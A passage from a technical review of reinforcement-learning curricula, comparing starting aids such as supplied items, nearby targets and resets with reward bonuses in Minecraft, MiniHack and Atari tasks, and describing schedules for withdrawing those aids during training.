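The world the agent will eventually face also matters. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) describes cases where agents trained without noise did better in a noisy test world than agents trained with the noise. Co-Reyes and colleagues found gains from training in a noisy world and testing in a static one. Neither result supports a general rule that training should be more or less random than the test.

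### How far the comparison carries

The gridworlds have only 64 squares, and an agent in the middle of the map sees 25 of them at once, so even resources on opposite sides are only a few steps out of view. Distances in Minecraft are much longer, so the same kind of aid could save much more time there, or it could leave the agent with a much longer search to learn once the aid is gone.

Whether designers place lettuce and carrots near the agent or reward it for picking them up, they must already know that a salad needs both. If they place the ingredients nearby, however, they don't have to decide how much reward a carrot should earn compared with the finished salad.

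The bonuses were also weak baselines, because neither scheme was potential-based and the paper gives only one size for each. The aids did better than these bonuses, but the experiments don't show how the aids would compare with well-designed reward shaping.

The results in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that better bonuses can help a lot. The experiments used MiniGrid, the family of gridworlds on which Co-Reyes and colleagues built their first four tasks, but with resets and a different training algorithm. In one task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Hand-made bonuses raised the success rate, averaged over 10 training runs, from 2.3% to 100%. These bonuses were not potential-based either, so a bonus can work very well without that guarantee.

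Success depended heavily on the quality of the bonus. On a harder task with a key and a corridor, hand-made bonuses raised the success rate from 11.7% to 29.2%. Bonuses that a language model wrote and revised after short trial runs raised it to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs. For the key-and-door task, the model at one point wrote a bonus of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In a world of four connected rooms, agents with no bonus did best, succeeding 27.2% of the time, compared with 17.7% for agents with hand-made bonuses.

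These results also weaken another comparison from 2020. Co-Reyes and colleagues tried random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and found that the agent still struggled in the factory. But Wang and colleagues found that the method's success depends heavily on the size of the bonus. On a 5 × 5 version of the key-and-door task, the success rate was about 15% with one bonus size and 100% with a bonus a tenth as large. On the 8 × 8 version, none of the three sizes they tried worked.

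A potential-based bonus would not necessarily have done better in the 2020 experiments. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), an agent that learns from a fixed sequence of experience ends up with the same policy whether it receives a potential-based bonus or starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The paper also cites earlier work on ε-greedy exploration, the kind that Co-Reyes and colleagues used, in which the speed of learning depended on how optimistic the initial estimates were relative to the potentials. For sparse rewards, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* proposes adding a suitable constant to every potential. This leaves the preferences between states unchanged, but it matches the bonuses to the initial estimates and speeds learning. A fair comparison would have to include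 that kind of tuning.

### When to use which

Bonuses are the better choice when the designer cannot change the environment, as with a physical robot at a customer's site or a game on somebody else's server. They also suit tasks with a few clear, one-time milestones that a program can detect, such as picking up a key and opening a door. They suit milking a cow in Minecraft, which sparse-reward agents never did, because rewarding the agent for approaching the cow is easier than arranging a series of closer cows.

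An aid is better than an extra reward when the designer can supply the missing object but cannot easily measure progress. Distance is a poor measure if walls are in the way or the prey runs off, and a bonus for each item collected is risky if the agent can drop the item and collect it again. Aids that run out through ordinary play, like the docile deer, are especially convenient because the agent gradually meets the original task without the designer having to schedule their removal. If the main problem is that agents get stuck, ordinary resets are the simplest to try. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that even resets at random times speed learning, and that on a test task they did so without changing the optimal policy. Where resets are impossible, a moderately changeable world may give some of the same benefit.

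Many tasks need both a helpful reward and helpful starts, and their relative importance varies by task. When Park and colleagues removed the shaped reward from their three simulated robots, the robot hand scored 0, the same as without its varied starting positions. The humanoid lost 2,317 points, somewhat more than it had lost without varied starts. The four-legged robot lost 2,744 points, although it had done slightly better without varied starts. The study varied starting positions rather than providing helpful items, so it allows only an indirect comparison with such items.

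Combining the methods can help, but the evidence is limited. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) added rewards designed by a language model to a traffic-light controller that was already training on scenarios of adjustable difficulty. The average return rose by only about 1%, from 157.0 to 158.9, but the spread between training runs fell by more than half. Each version had only four runs, and the version with extra rewards also steered the controller towards a policy suggested by the language model. Training on a different set of scenarios without the extra rewards produced a higher average return, 160.2, and a wider spread.

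Adjusting one thing at a time is also safer. Park and colleagues had a language model redesign parts of the four-legged robot's training environment. It scored 0.986 when it redesigned only the reward and 0.967 when it redesigned only the observations, but 0.196 when it redesigned both together. A designer who wants both an aid and a bonus can therefore start with whichever removes the step that agents never complete early in training, and add the other only if agents still fail when tested without the aid and under the original reward.

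## Choosing which items and resources to supply

An agent that always starts with an aid gets no practice at the steps the aid lets it skip. Before training, a designer can identify most of the skills the agent will lack by listing every step from a start without aids to the goal and marking the steps that each candidate aid removes. A missing skill does not matter if the aid will always be available when people use the agent. Otherwise, the agent has to learn the skipped step in separate training, or the designer has to remove the aid before training ends.

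### Getting wool from a bare start

Minecraft players usually get wool by shearing a sheep. Shears are a prerequisite item, meaning an object the agent must hold before the target step is possible, and they take two iron ingots to make. An agent that begins with nothing therefore has about a dozen things to do:

| Step from the bare start | With shears in the inventory | With a sheep nearby |
|---|---|---|
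| 1. Find a tree | Skipped | Practised |
| 2. Chop logs | Skipped | Practised |
| 3. Make planks, sticks and a crafting table, and place the table | Skipped | Practised |
| 4. Make a wooden pickaxe | Skipped | Practised |
| 5. Find and mine stone | Skipped | Practised |
| 6. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and place the furnace | Skipped | Practised |
| 7. Find and mine iron ore | Skipped | Practised |
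| 8. Smelt two iron ingots | Skipped | Practised |
| 9. Make the shears | Skipped | Practised |
| 10. Find a sheep | Practised | Skipped |
| 11. Walk up to the sheep | Practised | Mostly skipped |
| 12. Hold the shears and use them on the sheep | Practised | Practised |

Starting with shears removes nine of the twelve steps, and placing a sheep nearby removes most of the rest. An agent with both aids can earn its first reward within seconds, but it learns only to use shears on a sheep in front of it.

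The skipped steps are also the hardest part of the task. Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on making a pair of shears, among other tasks. The plan has 61 steps even though the agent starts with pickaxes, and the system succeeded in 43% of 30 episodes.

A smaller aid leaves the agent more to practise. If it starts with two iron ingots instead of the shears, it still has to make the shears (step 9). The plan for Yuan and colleagues' own wool task has only three steps, which fits making the shears, finding a sheep and shearing it, so they seem to have made this choice. Starting with a stone pickaxe would leave the mining and smelting to the agent as well. Working backwards through the list gives smaller and smaller aids. A reasonable choice is the smallest one with which an untrained agent still earns a reward now and then.

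The list should include other routes to the goal. A Minecraft player can also get wool without shears, by killing a sheep. An agent that starts without shears may learn to do this, while one that always has shears may never try it. If the designer wants the sheep to survive, that alone is a reason to supply shears.

For long tasks, a program can work out the steps and what each one needs. Yuan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 describe what each Minecraft skill uses up, requires and yields. They checked the 55 descriptions against a Minecraft database and corrected six mistakes. Their planner works backwards from the goal and leaves out anything the agent already has. Running such a planner with and without the supplied items shows which steps the items remove. The plan for an iron pickaxe has 117 steps and 16 different skills when the agent starts with bare hands, and 95 steps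 and 14 skills when it starts with the tools supplied in Yuan and colleagues' test task. The tools remove 22 steps but only two skills, because many of the steps repeat the same skills.

### The settings MineDojo offers

In MineDojo, a designer can add most of these aids with a line or two of code. The main settings in MineDojo's *Task Customization* are:

| Setting | What the designer can choose | Skill it removes or eases |
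|---|---|---|
| Starting inventory | Items for 41 slots, including both hands and worn armour, with up to 64 of each | Gathering materials and making the items, and also equipping them if they start in the hand |
| Animals at the start | The kind of animal and a region around the agent, such as 7 × 7 × 7 blocks | Searching for the animal |
| Ores and other targets | How common they are, and how near | Prospecting |
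| Starting health and food | 0 to 20 for each | Finding food and recovering from damage, at first |
| Block-breaking speed | A multiplier; at 10, a log takes one bare-handed hit instead of four or five | Hitting the same block without a break |
| Position and landscape | Starting coordinates, and one type of landscape for the whole world | Travelling to suitable land |

Starting health and food are unusual because their effect depends on the length of the episode. A full food bar only postpones hunger. In long episodes the agent still has to learn to eat, but if every episode ends before the bar runs low, the agent never has to. The designer should therefore check how long the supply lasts as well as how large it is.

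Block-breaking speed is part of the world's rules (P), not the start state. Yuan and colleagues set the speed multiplier to 10 when training the agent to mine and kept it there in their ore-mining tests. Those tests, including the one for making shears, therefore do not show how well the agent mines at normal speed.

MineDojo's *Simulation Customization* adds settings for open-ended play. The agent can start in a village, which can provide shelter and crops, so it has less need to build or farm. The designer can also switch off monsters to protect the agent. Other commands can place an animal or a block at a chosen spot, move the agent, or fill or empty its inventory while an episode is running. The designer can use these for a quick check of dependence by removing the agent's shears halfway through an episode and seeing whether it tries to replace them.

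A simulator may not apply the chosen start state to every episode. By default, MineDojo begins a new episode without generating a new world, which makes resets about 100 times faster. As a result, the chosen health and food apply only to the first episode, and trees the agent has felled stay felled. An agent that always starts beside the same few trees will gradually use them up, so later episodes start harder than the designer intended. The designer can turn off fast resets and accept slower training, or look at some start states from late in training to check that the supplied items and resources are still there.

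### What agents miss when their targets are nearby

Plan4MC gives the clearest measurements of how nearby targets in Minecraft affect training and the skills that agents don't get to practise. Yuan and colleagues first compared training success on five skills with the target farther away and closer. All the agents also received extra rewards for intermediate progress.

| Skill | Target farther away | Target closer |
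|---|---|---|
| Milking a cow | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Shearing a sheep | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Killing a cow | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Killing a sheep | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Chopping a log | 0.00 | 0.44 |

With the closer start, agents went from never chopping a log to doing so regularly. This fits the short distances that an untrained agent covers in a random walk. Killing animals remained difficult even with the animal close by, probably because a cow or sheep runs away when hit and the agent has to chase it. Agents that learned by imitating recorded play scored 0.25 for killing a cow, 0.27 for killing a sheep and 0.16 for chopping a log. The closer start beat imitation only on the log.

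Yuan and colleagues then built a full system from skills like these and tested it on 40 longer tasks. They had trained the milking and shearing skills with the animal up to 10 blocks away, and the killing skills with it up to 2 blocks away. In the test tasks, cows and sheep could be 30 blocks away. In one version of the system, each skill had to find its own target. In the standard version, a separate finding skill first brought the agent within 3 blocks of the target.

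| Skill | Training | Test, skill finds its own target | Test, finding skill goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking a cow | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Shearing a sheep | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Killing a cow | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Killing a sheep | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Chopping a log | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Mining cobblestone | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Success rates for all six skills dropped sharply without the finding skill. A seventh skill, placing a block, requires no search, and its success rate hardly changed, at 0.79 without the finding skill and 0.77 with it. So the missing search explains most of the drop. A designer could have predicted this with the step-listing procedure, but only by listing finding a sheep and shearing it as separate steps. Yuan and colleagues say that no earlier work had made this separation.

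The collapse hurt some whole tasks less than one might expect from the success rates in the table. Those rates must be per attempt, because the planner retries a failed skill and the agent may eventually find a sheep by chance. The system still got wool in 40% of episodes without the finding skill, compared with 53% when it had the skill. Each figure comes from 30 episodes, so the gap is only four episodes. Tasks that started with finding a tree suffered more. The system made a wooden pickaxe in 7% of episodes without the finding skill and 53% with it.

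For the shortest tasks, nearby targets may have been unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues also trained ordinary agents directly on each test task for 7 million steps, the total used for all of Plan4MC's skills. These agents got wool in 50% of episodes, about as often as the full Plan4MC system, and mutton in 35%, compared with 33% for the full system. But they averaged only 0.3% success on the ten tasks that began with cutting trees.

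### Training the search separately

The finding skill is one way to teach a step that an aid removes. A high-level policy chooses where the agent should go next based on where it has been, and a low-level policy moves it there. The high-level policy earns a reward of 1 for each new 10 × 10 patch that the agent enters within a 110 × 110 area. The low-level policy earns reward when the agent gets closer to the chosen place and when it looks where it is going. The agent explores until a simulated distance sensor detects the target, then walks up to it.

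The same finding skill works for sheep, cows and trees because it doesn't depend on what the agent is looking for. Training it took about 1.5 million of the 7 million training steps. But it searches inefficiently because it can't favour the places where a particular target is likely to be. It also relies on the distance sensor, which none of the tests removed. Yuan and colleagues believe that a program that recognises objects in the image could replace the sensor.

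The starts a designer arranges may still differ from the ones the agent reaches by itself. For example, the designer may always put the sheep on open ground, while the finding skill may bring the agent to a sheep behind a tree. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the six skills without placed targets. In each training episode, the finding skill explored until it reached a target, and then the skill being trained took over. This method is also useful in environments that have no command for placing a target. They compare it to Go-Explore, which returns an agent to promising states it has reached before and explores from there.

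| Skill | Test success after training with placed targets | Test success after training from self-reached starts |
|---|---|---|
| Milking a cow | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Shearing a sheep | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Killing a cow | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Killing a sheep | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chopping a log | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Mining cobblestone | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Both sets of tests began with the finding skill. Four of the six skills improved, as did average success on three of the four groups of tasks. Success rose most on tasks that began with cutting trees, from 41.7% to 54.3%. It fell from 26.7% to 19.7% on the ore-mining tasks, so starting points that the agent reaches itself are not always better.

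Chopping logs was the only one of the six skills that had a much higher success rate in the tests (0.45) than in this kind of training (0.25). Yuan and colleagues explain that during training, the finding skill often led the agent to trees it had already partly cut down. MineDojo's fast resets can cause this kind of drift.

Self-reached starts work only once the agent is good at finding targets, because an agent that rarely reaches a sheep gets little practice at shearing. A designer can therefore use placed targets at first and switch to self-reached starts when the agent's finding skill improves. The same approach could apply to items. An agent that has learned to use shears could later practise with shears it has made itself, though making them takes so long that it would get far fewer attempts.

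### An item in the inventory or on the floor

*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduces MiniHack, a toolkit built from the parts of NetHack, a grid-based dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and items. MiniHack offers a similar choice on a smaller scale, since some of its tasks come in several versions that differ in how much the agent starts with.

One group of tasks requires the agent to cross a river of lava. According to MiniHack's *Lava Crossing*, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the other side. It can float across with a potion, ring or boots, or freeze the lava with a wand or horn. The other group involves a wand of death, which kills almost any monster it hits.

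| Task | What the agent has at the start | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, inventory version | Levitation potion or ring in the inventory | Use it and cross |
| Lava, pick-up version | The same item on the floor | Pick it up, use it and cross |
| LavaCross | A random levitation or freezing item at a random place | Find the item, pick it up, work out how to use it and cross |
| WoD-Easy | Wand in the inventory | Zap a sleeping monster |
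| WoD-Medium | Wand on the floor | Pick it up, kill a sleeping monster and reach the stairs |
| WoD-Hard | Wand somewhere on the level | Find it, kill a monster that is awake and hostile, and reach the stairs |

Picking up a potion is hard for an untrained agent. The agent has 75 commands to choose from, and only a few of them move it, so it wanders slowly. When it reaches the potion, it must choose the one command that picks it up, and it gets no reward for doing so. Using the item then takes several commands in the right order. To put on a ring, for example, the agent must choose the command, then the ring, and then a hand.

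Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in five runs per task. The agents mastered the simplified versions but made no progress on WoD-Medium or LavaCross in any run. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, meaning that the agents tried too few combinations of situations and commands.

These results do not show that the agents failed because they had to pick up the item, since WoD-Medium also adds the walk to the stairs and LavaCross also varies the item and its location. The inventory and pick-up versions of the lava task allow a cleaner comparison because, for a given item, they differ only in whether the agent has to collect it. However, the paper reports the pick-up versions as learning curves, without final success rates. A designer can measure the effect of skipping a single step by building two versions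 of a task that differ only in that step.

MiniHack's *Simple Tasks* could also teach a skipped step separately. They include eating food, putting on armour, praying at an altar and kicking open a locked door. Each comes in a version with fixed positions and one with random positions, and all but the door task also come in a version with a distracting object and monster. An agent that always starts with the potion in its inventory could learn to pick things up in the armour task, because it has to collect the armour before wearing it. The eating task would be less reliable, because the agent can also eat the food straight off the floor.

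### What newer agents manage without the item

Agents with better exploration methods have since solved some of the tasks that the 2021 agents could not. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) tested AMIGo, in which a second policy acts as a teacher and sets the agent intermediate goals that get harder over time. Each goal is a place to reach in the original version, and a message that the game displays, such as one announcing that the minotaur is dead, in a new version called L-AMIGo. The agent earns an extra reward for each goal it meets.

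AMIGo and L-AMIGo both scored 1.00 on WoD-Medium, the maximum, without starting with the wand. On WoD-Hard, AMIGo scored 0.00 and L-AMIGo 0.85. These scores are averages over the middle half of five runs, and the confidence interval for L-AMIGo on WoD-Hard is 0.00 to 0.90, so the agent probably learned nothing in some runs. The simple alternative of rewarding the agent for every message failed because the agent settled for easy ones, for example by walking into the nearest wall.

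Another aid is to shorten the list of commands. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) tested several methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, using seven tasks, including LavaCross and WoD-Hard. None of the methods could solve these tasks with the full list of commands. Some agents collected the reward with commands that produced new messages but changed nothing in the game, such as trying to pay an absent shopkeeper. The paper therefore kept only the useful commands, such as moving, picking up, drinking and zapping. With the shorter list, its new method did well overall on the seven tasks.

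This aid removes the choice of command at every step in the step list. An agent trained this way has learned to pick up and use an item, but only by choosing from a handful of commands. If it later gets the full list, it has no experience of the other commands and may waste time on them. The aid has no such drawback if the agent will have the same short list after training.

Language models can attempt the same tasks without being trained on them, because the text they learned from includes a good deal about NetHack. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, on seven MiniHack tasks. The model used either basic game commands or ready-made skills, which are short programs with names like "pickup_wand" and "zap_monster". On the hard wand-of-death task, where the agent has to find the wand, GPT-5 succeeded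 in 28% of episodes with basic commands and 97% with skills. On the hardest task, which combines a maze, a lava river and a minotaur that the agent must kill with the wand, the rates were 0% and 25%.

So GPT-5 had much less trouble deciding what to do than carrying it out one command at a time. The ready-made skills remove the steps that are hardest to get right, such as choosing the correct inventory letter and the direction to zap. Some remove even more, such as the seven extra skills that Cupiał and colleagues wrote for MiniHack's lava and levitation problems, which include one for crossing a lava river.

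They also used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on the full game of NetHack, with the change in game score as the reward. After the same number of training updates, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with basic commands. The comparison somewhat favours the skills, because one skill can carry out many game moves, so the agents with skills saw more of the game per decision.

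A set of skills will always have gaps. In one episode, a guard told GPT-5 to drop its gold, which no ready-made skill could do. GPT-5 also had the basic commands, so it used them to drop the gold, walked out, and went back to using skills. When Cupiał and colleagues tested another model with whole groups of skills removed, performance generally fell less if the model still had the basic commands.

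Keeping the basic commands alongside the skills reduced performance only slightly. With both, the two trained models gained 8.6 times as much dungeon depth as with basic commands alone. They also gained more than with skills alone, though their final depth was slightly lower. The main drawback was expense, since across 14 untrained models, an episode with both skills and commands cost 2.3 times as much to run as one with skills only. A designer who supplies ready-made skills should usually leave the basic commands available too, so that the agent can still practise the steps that the skills would otherwise do for it.

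## Withdrawing the help during training

If an agent will have to work without its aids, the designer has to remove them at some point in training so that it can practice without them. An agent that loses them too early goes back to searching at random for a reward, while one that has them too long keeps practicing what it already knows. Safety filters and hints for language models raise the same problem, but it is easiest to see with starting items and positions.

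There are four common methods. Suppose that an agent is learning to feed itself and that the aid is bread near its starting point:

| Method | Procedure | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Supply that runs out | Leave ten loaves near the start and never replace them | How fast the agent eats them |
| Fixed schedule | Supply ten loaves for 1,000 episodes, five for the next 1,000, then none | The designer, in advance |
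| Schedule driven by success | Take away one loaf whenever the agent survives in at least half of its recent episodes | The agent's performance |
| Permanent mixture | Supply the loaves in half of all episodes, throughout training | Nothing, since the proportions never change |

Help from a limited supply, like the docile deer in the hunting task, ends only if the agent lives long enough to exhaust it. If each episode restores the loaves and ends before the agent has eaten them all, the agent never trains without help.

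When aided and unaided episodes are mixed throughout training, the aided ones provide rewards to learn from while the others provide practice at the real task. Tavakoli and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that has to throw a ball into a goal. The agent kept a record of its best episodes and sometimes restarted from a state in one of them. In tests from the original start, it learned to score just under 50% in all 42 training runs. Without the restarts, the agent learned nothing useful in 80% of runs. The experiment included only runs in which the arm had hit the goal by luck early on, about one in ten, so the restarts helped the agent build on a rare success rather than find the first one.

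### Moving the start on a fixed schedule

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, used starting points from a demonstration, a recording of one reasonably good attempt at the task. The agent begins near the end of the recording, and the starting point moves back until the agent begins where the demonstrator did. This can take away items as well as put the agent further from the goal, because each saved state includes the inventory. In a recording of the wool task, the agent would lose the shears first, then the iron ingots, then the furnace.

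In one experiment, the agents had to cross mazes of 24 × 24 squares. The schedule was:

| From training epoch | Steps left in the demonstration at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 350 | 4 to 7 |
| 700 | 8 to 15 |
| 1,050 | 16 to 31 |
| 1,400 | 32 to 63 |
| 1,750 | All (the bare start) |

After 2,000 epochs, agents with this schedule solved all 100 mazes within five steps of the shortest route. Agents that started at random points along the demonstration solved 91%, and agents that always began at the start of the maze solved none. When the demonstrations were five steps longer than necessary, the random-start agents solved 98% and the scheduled agents 94%, so in the mazes the gradual schedule mainly saved training time.

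The schedule mattered much more in Pommerman, a four-player game in which the players try to blow each other up and a match can last 800 steps. When agents were rewarded only for the final result, those that started at random points learned almost nothing about playing from the real start, while those whose starting points followed the schedule learned to beat their opponents.

Resnick and colleagues found that moving the start too quickly ruins training, while moving it too slowly only makes training take longer. They also tried waiting for the agent to reach a set success rate before each move, which worked but was too slow. They suspect that the agent needs only enough experience of each group of states to judge roughly how promising they are, and can perfect its play later.

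### Growing the starts outward from the goal

A designer with no demonstration can build easy starts from the goal itself. The method of Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, needs just one state in which the task is already done, such as a ring at the bottom of its peg. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose states from the current list of starts, which at first contains only the goal state. Take 50 random actions from each and add every state along the way to the list, until it holds 10,000.
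2. Draw 200 starts from the list, and add 100 from a record of starts that were useful in earlier rounds.
3. Train the agent from these 300 starts, choosing among them at random.
4. Use the training episodes to estimate the agent's success rate from each start.
5. Keep the starts with a success rate between 10% and 90%, and add them to the record.

An agent that succeeds from a start less than 10% of the time gets too little reward to learn much, while one that succeeds more than 90% of the time has little left to learn. The starts in between are near the limit of what the agent can do, and a short random walk from one of them usually ends somewhere only slightly harder. The random walk also ensures that every new start is physically possible, whereas changing a robot arm's joint positions directly might put the arm inside the peg.

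Florensa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to slide a ring onto a tight peg or turn a key in a lock. Agents that trained on the full range of starts throughout training succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final position. Agents that worked outward from the goal learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. A version without the filter in step 5 also beat ordinary training but learned more slowly.

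The method requires that random actions can lead from the goal back to the real starts. This is reasonable for a ring on a peg but not for much of Minecraft, where no sequence of actions turns an iron pickaxe back into ore. The starts it generates also spread in every direction, including away from the real start. This may be why the method did poorly in the mazes of Resnick and colleagues, where even its best training run found a near-shortest route in only 51% of cases.

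*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gradually moves the agent's practice starts back to the original start. The method is for physical robots, which are impractical to reset thousands of times, so the agent has to travel to each practice start by itself. Among the states from which it expects a high enough return, it picks the one nearest the original start. As the agent improves, states farther from the goal qualify, until it is practising from the original start. This method also needs a world where the agent can reverse what it has done.

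### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, combined a demonstration with a schedule that advanced as the agent succeeded. In this Atari game, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes.

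The agent began near the end of the recording and played 1,024 copies of the game at once. Each copy started at a random point in a short stretch before the current reset point. Because the agent's network had a memory, the program first replayed the moves leading up to that point and left them out of the training data. An episode counted as a success if the agent scored at least as many points as the demonstrator had from the same place. Whenever at least 20% of episodes succeeded, the program moved the reset point earlier, until it reached the beginning of the game.

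The finished agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the demonstration but collected more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about. Training took 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they ran it only once and could not measure how reliable the method is. On two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked for the whole sequence.

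The agent had also learned a rather narrow route through the game. Its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated its previous action a quarter of the time, and to 8,400 when 1% of its actions were random. Even an agent that has learned to play from the normal start without help may therefore fail if a small disturbance takes it off the demonstrated path.

Salimans and Chen also tried a schedule fixed in advance, and found that adjusting the schedule to the agent's success was crucial for good results. Resnick and colleagues found such adjustment too slow, but the two findings are compatible if the threshold is low. A rule that moves the start at a 20% success rate keeps it in place while the agent is failing almost every time, without waiting for mastery. A designer who cannot tune a fixed schedule by trial and error should probably begin with a rule like this.

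Later methods use several demonstrations to cover more of the real starts. In *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024) gave each demonstration its own reset point, which moved back toward the start after a set number of successes in a row. On a set of simulated robot tasks with five demonstrations, the agent needed about 241,000 steps to succeed reliably from the first state of every demonstration. With a single schedule for all five, it needed about 415,000. Restarting at random points along the demonstrations had not worked after a million steps. Shorter time limits for starts near the goal also helped. Without them, the separate schedules took 335,000 steps.

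At that point the agent can handle five starting positions, but the real task may have thousands. Tao and colleagues therefore added a second stage that uses only original starts. It prioritizes starts from which the agent sometimes succeeds, then those from which it never does, and finally those it has mastered. This stage helped most when there were few demonstrations.

### Items carried over in Minecraft

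In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a mixture of aided and bare starts throughout training in Minecraft. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a named item, such as a sapling or a diamond pickaxe, and then received another request. Each episode lasted up to 30 minutes. The next began in a new world, with a 50% chance that the agent kept its inventory from the end of the previous one.

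The help was meant to spare the agent from gathering every prerequisite item each time it practised a difficult request. In preliminary runs, Kanitscheider and colleagues saw "slightly faster learning", but they published no comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The best agent learned to obtain 82 of 107 items, a figure that almost certainly includes successes with carried-over items. The training program kept a running average of the success rate for each item, and the paper describes no separate test starting from an empty inventory. Items also carried over between requests within an episode, so even an agent that began an episode with nothing might have had a pickaxe by its second request. Since a kept inventory could itself contain kept items, about a quarter of episodes began with items from at least two earlier episodes.

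The agent also needed a success rate of only 5% for an item to count. Suppose half of its attempts began with an iron pickaxe, and it obtained a diamond in 12% of those and in none of the others. Its average would be 6%, so the diamond would be on the list. The 82 items are therefore those the agent could sometimes obtain within five minutes, often with a head start. It may be able to obtain fewer items when it starts with nothing, especially gold and diamond items, which need the most preparation. Starting with nothing would hardly affect its ability to obtain dirt and saplings.

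The figure is more useful for comparing versions of the training. The simplest version reached 17 items, adding a bonus for collecting new items raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items the agent had not yet learned raised it to about 70. Choosing requests according to the agent's progress brought it to 82. The paper describes the same carry-over rule for all of these versions. It shows only one run of each, but Kanitscheider and colleagues found little variation between runs. However, a better agent ends its episodes with better tools and so gets a larger head start in the next, which may have widened the gaps.

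### How large each step can be

Resnick and colleagues also estimated how the cost of training depends on the size of each step back. Suppose that the bare start is M moves from the goal, that an untrained agent moves in the right direction with probability α, and that the start moves back m moves at a time. The amount of training then grows roughly as

(M²/m) × α⁻ᵐ.

If α is one half, the estimate is about 2M² for steps of one or two moves, 4M² for steps of four, 32M² for steps of eight, and 4,096M² for steps of 16. Somewhat larger steps therefore do little harm, but the estimate grows rapidly beyond a certain size. It rests on strong simplifying assumptions, and the paper's own maze schedule succeeded with steps of up to 32 moves, probably because a neural network can apply what it learns in one square to similar ones nearby.

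The burning-forest experiments of Liu and David show how abrupt the failure can be. Besides the full designed sequence of six maps, which ends on the target map, they tried sequences that began at later maps, with 50,000 steps of training on each map:

| Maps in the sequence | Total training steps | Success on the target map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 2 to 6 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 200,000 | 100% |
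| 4 to 6 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 5 and 6 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 6 only | 300,000 | 0% |

The shorter sequences probably failed at the start, when agents with no training began on map 5. The move from map 5 to map 6 was not too large in itself, since all the successful agents made it. The shorter sequences also had less training in total, but this does not explain the failure, because the full sequence still reached 100% with only 10,000 steps of training on each map.

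A designer can also misjudge which steps are large. Liu and David rated a map's difficulty by the share of direct routes that fire blocked, which made map 3 only moderately hard. Yet an agent trained on map 3 alone for 300,000 steps never accumulated a positive reward, and the agent whose training sequence began with map 3 was stuck for a long time before it recovered.

### Choosing the order

If there are several aids, the designer also has to decide which to remove first. An agent with a sword, nearby food and armour could lose them in six orders, and it may not be obvious which is easiest to learn from. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, let the program try many orders. They treat the possible environments as points in a network, with an arrow from each one to its slightly harder versions. For these aids, the network would run from a start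 with all three to a start with none, through every combination in between.

Their algorithm, PATH, follows many routes through the network at once. When the agent's average return in an environment passes a threshold, the route moves on to a harder version chosen at random. If the agent has not passed after a set number of tries, PATH abandons the route and begins another from an easy environment. Later in training, PATH gives the agent more practice in environments where it seems to have the most left to learn, and starts several new routes from those the agent has just mastered.

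Liu and Chen tested PATH on mazes with up to 60 blocks, adding one to five at each step. PATH's agents solved 99.4% of 1,000 random mazes, compared with 95.0% for agents trained on random mazes in no particular order. On ten difficult hand-made mazes, PATH's agents averaged about 98%, compared with about 80% for ACCEL, an earlier method that also makes mazes gradually harder but does not wait for the agent to master each one. PATH never reached its second phase in this experiment, so its advantage came from following random routes and checking for mastery, not from choosing the order cleverly.

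The choice mattered more for a two-legged walker on rough ground, where gaps, stumps, stairs and uneven surfaces can all increase the difficulty at once. PATH's agents could cross 11% of 1,000 random terrains, while ACCEL's could cross 4%. The full algorithm also did better than either of its phases alone. With random routes, agents improved quickly at first and then levelled off. When routes were chosen by what the agent had left to learn, progress was slower at first but continued. For a handful of aids, random orders with a mastery check are therefore a sensible place to start.

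### Signs that the withdrawal is going wrong

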